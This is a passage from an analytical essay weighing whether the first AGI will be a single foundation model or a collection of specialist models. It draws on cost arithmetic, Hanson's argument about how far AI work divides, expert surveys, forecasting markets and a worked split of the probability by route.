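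The remaining calls are also the most relevant to AGI. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey of the field, recommends small models as the default and large ones for the hardest cases, such as judgements that affect safety or reasoning that combines many facts. Belcak and colleagues likewise favour mixed systems where a task needs general reasoning. These systems still contain a large general model, so they are consistent with the component claim.

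### Training costs and running costs

The price of a call leaves out the cost of building the system. If K specialists cost F each to build and c per request to run, then handling Q requests costs

K · F + Q · c

One general model that costs G to build and g per request to run would cost

G + Q · g

In an invented example, an economy needs 200 specialists that cost $50 million each to train from scratch, or $10 billion in total. The general model costs $5 billion to train. A request costs 0.1 cents with a specialist and 1 cent with the general model. The specialists become cheaper overall after about 556 billion requests, when their lower running costs have made up for the extra $5 billion of training.

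Now suppose that developers distil the specialists from the general model for $1 million each. This makes each specialist far cheaper to build, but somebody has to train the general model first. If F′ is the cost of distilling one specialist, the total is

G + K · F′ + Q · c

| Requests | Specialists trained from scratch | One general model | Specialists distilled from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | $10.1 billion | $6.0 billion | $5.3 billion |
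| 1 trillion | $11.0 billion | $15.0 billion | $6.2 billion |

The general model and the distilled specialists both include G in their cost, so G doesn't affect the choice between them. Distillation pays for itself after about 22 billion requests, when the saving on requests exceeds $200 million. A developer who downloads a free general model avoids paying G only because another company has already paid it.

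Training from scratch is cheaper than distillation only if F is less than G/K + F′. With 200 fields, the limit is $26 million per specialist. With 2,000 fields, it falls to $3.5 million, because the cost of the general model is spread over ten times as many specialists. Training each specialist from scratch therefore becomes harder to justify as the number of fields grows, and AGI has to cover a great many. The formula assumes that all the systems work equally well and that the list of fields is complete. If a mill buys a new kind of loom, training a new specialist from scratch costs another F, whereas a general model might need only some practice.

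The cost per request depends on how busy a system is. Suppose a processor costs $2 an hour and can handle 10,000 requests to a small model in that time. At full capacity, each request costs 0.02 cents. If the model serves a rare specialty and receives only 100 requests an hour, each costs 2 cents, twice the price of the general model in the example. A general model is easier to keep busy because it can draw requests from every field. Belcak and colleagues accept that this objection is valid and that the outcome depends on the case, but they expect better scheduling software to help small models share processors.

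### Cheaper work and new work

These savings are a good reason to expect specialised models in everyday use. They are weaker evidence about which kind of system will reach AGI first, because the first system to do something may be very expensive. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% run on ARC-AGI-3, for example, came first despite costing nearly $19,000.

The method that Belcak and colleagues recommend for replacing large models also starts with a general model that already does the job:

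1. Developers record an agent's calls to the large model until they have perhaps 10,000 to 100,000 examples.
2. They remove private information and group similar calls to find recurring tasks.
3. They choose a small model for each task and fine-tune it on the examples, sometimes training it to imitate the large model's answers.
4. They retrain the small models and the router from time to time as the work changes.

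If developers work this way, specialists will mostly take over jobs that a general model could already do. But the patchwork AGI hypothesis requires a network of agents to do things that no general model can do yet.

Investment also favours general models. Belcak and colleagues cite an estimate of $57 billion for the cloud infrastructure that hosts large language models, and list such spending as a barrier to small ones. Tom's Hardware reported that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned capital spending of $725 billion in 2026. That total covers much more than language models, but it suggests that the incentive to make large data centres pay has grown. Belcak and colleagues concede that large models have a considerable head start, which supports the claim that general models are likely to get there first, even if small models would have been the better investment.

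Diminishing returns could weaken the advantage of general models. Liao and colleagues accept that scaling works, but argue that each further improvement is harder to obtain and that developers should therefore pay more attention to systems of agents. But specialised models improve with scale in much the same way, so they have diminishing returns too. The argument is therefore a better reason to combine existing models than to train a separate one for every field.

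A network of agents also depends on companies using them. Tomašev and colleagues compare AI with electricity, which did not raise productivity much until businesses reorganised. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on profits stayed at 37%. This fits the comparison with electricity, but it could also mean that many companies find the technology disappointing. McKinsey's figures do not show whether the agents used one model or many.

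### How easily can AI work be divided?

The economist Robin Hanson distinguishes two kinds of lumpiness in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, his discussion of Drexler's report on AI services. Innovation is lumpy if a few large breakthroughs produce most of the progress, which might let one team suddenly get far ahead. Tasks are lumpy if dividing them among separate services is inefficient. Hanson had long argued that innovation is rarely very lumpy, and he reads Drexler as making a similar argument about tasks.

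Hanson judges how far AI work will divide by drawing on research into why companies make some things themselves and buy others. Companies tend to do better making something themselves when the work needs close coordination with their main decisions, or when it is hard to write a useful contract with a supplier. Otherwise, smaller firms tend to be more efficient. Marx and Engels expected a few giant firms to take over the economy, and Hanson thinks people who expect a single AI to do everything are making a similar mistake.

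By this test, translating the loom's manual is easy to buy as a separate service because the customer can specify the job completely. The hospital dispute is harder to divide because whoever writes the instructions for the scan reader must already understand the contract.

Dividing a task can also slow it down. Hanson quotes Peter McCluskey, who considered a case where people divide the search for a cancer cure into smaller goals so that they can check each one. McCluskey guessed that the checks might delay the cure by hours or by months, compared with a single agent working alone. A delay of hours would hardly matter, but a delay of months could give a company a strong incentive to use the single agent.

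Events since 2019 support Hanson more on innovation than on tasks. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen fairly steadily, and the lead has passed between companies. But many tasks that once looked like separate services have proved easy to combine in a language model. Hanson could reply that a large model has a lot of internal structure, which he expected of any system that handles such a wide range of tasks.

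His comparison is also limited because companies and AI systems need not correspond one to one. One company can own a hundred specialist models. An economy with many AI suppliers could still depend on a few foundation models, because many companies can rent the same general model.

### What the surveys asked

In the survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of respondents doubted that scaling up current approaches would yield AGI. The Decoder reports that 67% of the participants worked in academia and 53% were in North America. Participants could choose which topics to answer questions about, and only 31% answered the section on robots and other embodied AI (AAAI, 2025). People with strong views on a topic may have been more likely to choose it, so the percentages might not represent the society's members, let alone the whole field.

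The Decoder reports that more than 60% of respondents thought a system approaching human-like reasoning would have to be at least half symbolic. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* reports that the vast majority did not expect neural networks alone to reach human-level intelligence. A foundation model could still supply the neural part of a partly symbolic system, so these answers do not favour separate specialists over general models.

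The AAAI survey's questions about agents are more relevant to the dispute over collections of systems. Of those who answered, 51.5% considered systems of several language-model agents essential for sustainable AI. In written comments, some respondents wanted modular systems in which language models play a part but do not dominate. However, sustainable AI is a different goal from AGI, and agents that run on the same language model would not be domain-specific systems.

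Survey forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive depend heavily on the question's wording. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, reports that AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, defined as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people. When the same survey asked about the full automation of all occupations, the median date was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to justify. Both questions referred to "machines", so a collection of domain-specific systems would count.

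The review also points out that knowledge of AI does not give experts a track record in predicting AGI. It cites a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute in which experts disagreed widely even about a definite event, whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a famous set of mathematical problems, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the likelihood at 81% and another quarter at 30%.

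### Current forecasts

Most forecasts predict when AGI will arrive but not by which route, though their definition of AGI or their method often favours one. Metaculus' July 2026 list of AGI questions includes its older question, on weakly general AI, and a harder one that requires a system to assemble a model car. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting world events) about AI that outperforms the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

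| Forecast | Median date | Would a collection of specialists count? |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | August 2028 | Only if it is unified |
| Metaculus, harder question | October 2032 | Only if it is unified |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | 2050 | Yes, if it performs well enough |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | 2047 | Yes, if it performs well enough |

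(The institute's dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The median chance that most of its panel would agree by then that AGI exists was 80%.)

These dates differ mostly because the forecasts set different standards for a system to meet, so the differences provide little evidence about which route is likely to be faster. Metaculus requires a unified system and the institute does not, yet Metaculus's dates are much earlier. Based on recent benchmark results, the institute also warned in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) that its median expert was probably underestimating progress substantially.

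The median forecast on the harder Metaculus question has moved later, even though language models have improved a great deal. In early 2025 the median was April 2030, with half of the probability between October 2026 and April 2038. A copy on Longterm Wiki from February 2026 shows April 2033. The model car task may be part of the reason, because a forecaster who expects rapid progress in text and code but slow progress in robotics will choose a late date.

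Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project rely more on the trend in METR's time horizons. Their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) puts the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. At that rate, a horizon of 16 hours in March 2026 would reach 2,000 hours, about a working year, in the second half of 2028. This date is an extrapolation, not their AGI forecast. METR mostly tests software work by agents that each run on one model, so anyone who forecasts AGI from this trend assumes that foundation models will keep improving and that their progress in software will matter for general ability.

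A few prediction questions are about the design of the first AGI. Barnett's Metaculus question, *Will the first AGI be based on deep learning?*, had a median forecast of 95% from 267 people in a copy from November 2024. Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers. AlphaFold and AlphaZero use it as much as language models do, so the answer rules out very few routes.

Manifold's *Are Transformers “the last technology to do all of ML” (before AGI)?* offers more choices. Traders gave 7% to Transformers scaling best without a major addition, 50% to breakthroughs that build on Transformers, 5% to a different kind of large foundation model, and 38% to a new paradigm. Only nine people had traded, using play money, so the percentages are very weak evidence. The options are also more about network design than about whether a system is broad or domain-specific. A Transformer trained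 only on chess is not a foundation model, and a new paradigm such as LeCun's JEPA could produce one. The rules of another Manifold question, *Will the first AGI be a transformer*, do allow for an AGI made of several models.

### Splitting the probability

A forecaster can make the route explicit by dividing the chance of AGI by a given year into three parts:

P(AGI) = P(one foundation model first) + P(collection containing one first) + P(neither first)

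The parts must not overlap, so the forecaster needs a rule for foundation models that use tools. One possible rule is to imagine removing every separately trained AI system but keeping ordinary software, such as a calculator. If what remains is still AGI, it counts as one foundation model.

The numbers below are purely illustrative.

| Design of the first AGI | Chance by the end of 2035 | Share if AGI arrives by then |
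|---|---|---|
| One foundation model | 28% | 56% |
| Collection containing a foundation model or a descendant of one | 18% | 36% |
| Neither | 4% | 8% |
| Total | 50% | 100% |

With these figures, the first-arrival claim has a 92% chance of being true if AGI arrives by the end of 2035. The necessity claim needs a separate estimate because it also depends on what developers could build later and whether they would need a foundation model to build a system in the "neither" row.

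The word "first" is essential, because more than one design could succeed by 2035. Suppose a forecaster gives one foundation model a 35% chance of reaching AGI by then, a collection containing one 30%, and any other design 5%. Adding these gives 70%, which counts some futures twice. If the three chances were independent, the probability of at least one success would be

1 − 0.65 × 0.70 × 0.95 ≈ 57%

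The routes are probably not independent, since a better foundation model would also improve a collection of systems that contained it. In the extreme case, the other designs succeed only if a single foundation model also does, and the total probability is just 35%.

The split also helps in comparing forecasts that define AGI differently. Suppose a question counts only unified systems, and a forecaster using the table expects all the single foundation models, half of the collections containing one and a quarter of the other designs to qualify. The chance that the first AGI qualifies is then 28% + 9% + 1% = 38%. Another forecaster who accepts any collection would say 50%, although the two agree about what is likely to happen. The first forecaster's answer could be slightly higher if a unified AGI might follow a non-qualifying collection before the end of 2035.

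### What the usual indicators miss

Governments and forecasters often use training compute as a sign of a model's ability. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has capabilities high enough to pose a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. By the usual estimate of 6 × parameters × training tokens, training Chinchilla took about 5.9 × 10²³. Twenty specialists, each trained with as much compute as Chinchilla, would together use about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, but each would be far below the threshold.

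The Act also lets the European Commission designate a model below the threshold, and the criteria include the tools the model can use. This reduces the problem, but the Commission still has to designate individual models, even though the important ability may come from how several work together. Training compute also doesn't measure what happens after training. A company could connect a thousand copies of a model through a new orchestrator without changing the training compute of any of them.

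Tests of single models have a similar gap, because testing specialists individually doesn't show how broad they are as a collection. Suppose a benchmark gives equal weight to 100 fields, and each of 100 specialists scores 90% in its own field and zero in the rest. Each specialist scores 0.9% overall, but a system that sends every question to the right specialist scores 90%. If it sends only 95% of questions to the right specialist and the rest score nothing, it still scores 85.5%.

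A better test would be to give the whole collection unfamiliar tasks, then give the same tasks to its best member with the same tools, time and computing power. The difference in scores would measure what the collection adds. Evaluators would also need to repeat the test when the orchestrator changes, since a better way of dividing work could raise the score without any new model.

### Observations that would change the odds

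If teams of different specialists regularly beat the best single model under such equal conditions, the odds should move towards a collection. The illustrative table gives 56% to one foundation model, 36% to a collection containing one, and 8% to neither. Suppose a forecaster thinks this result would have a 20% chance of appearing if the first route were going to win, 50% if the second were, and 40% if the third were. Multiplying each share by the matching chance and rescaling to 100% gives about 35%, 56% and 10% (the total is off by one because of rounding). Most of the change is between the two routes that include a foundation model.

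The opposite result would be evidence for a single model, especially if the advantage of teams kept shrinking as models improved. A foundation model that learned protein folding and robot control without losing accuracy elsewhere would also be evidence, because it would remove two of the main reasons for keeping specialists. A model that only called AlphaFold more skilfully would be weaker evidence, since it would still depend on a separate system.

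Better specialists trained from scratch would add little support for the "neither" row if each still needed a large dataset and its own team of engineers. A system with no broad pre-training would be much stronger evidence if it could handle the hospital dispute, or learn the loom and then several unrelated jobs with little practice. A sharp fall in the cost of training specialists from scratch would also support that row, provided the program building them did not itself depend on a language model.
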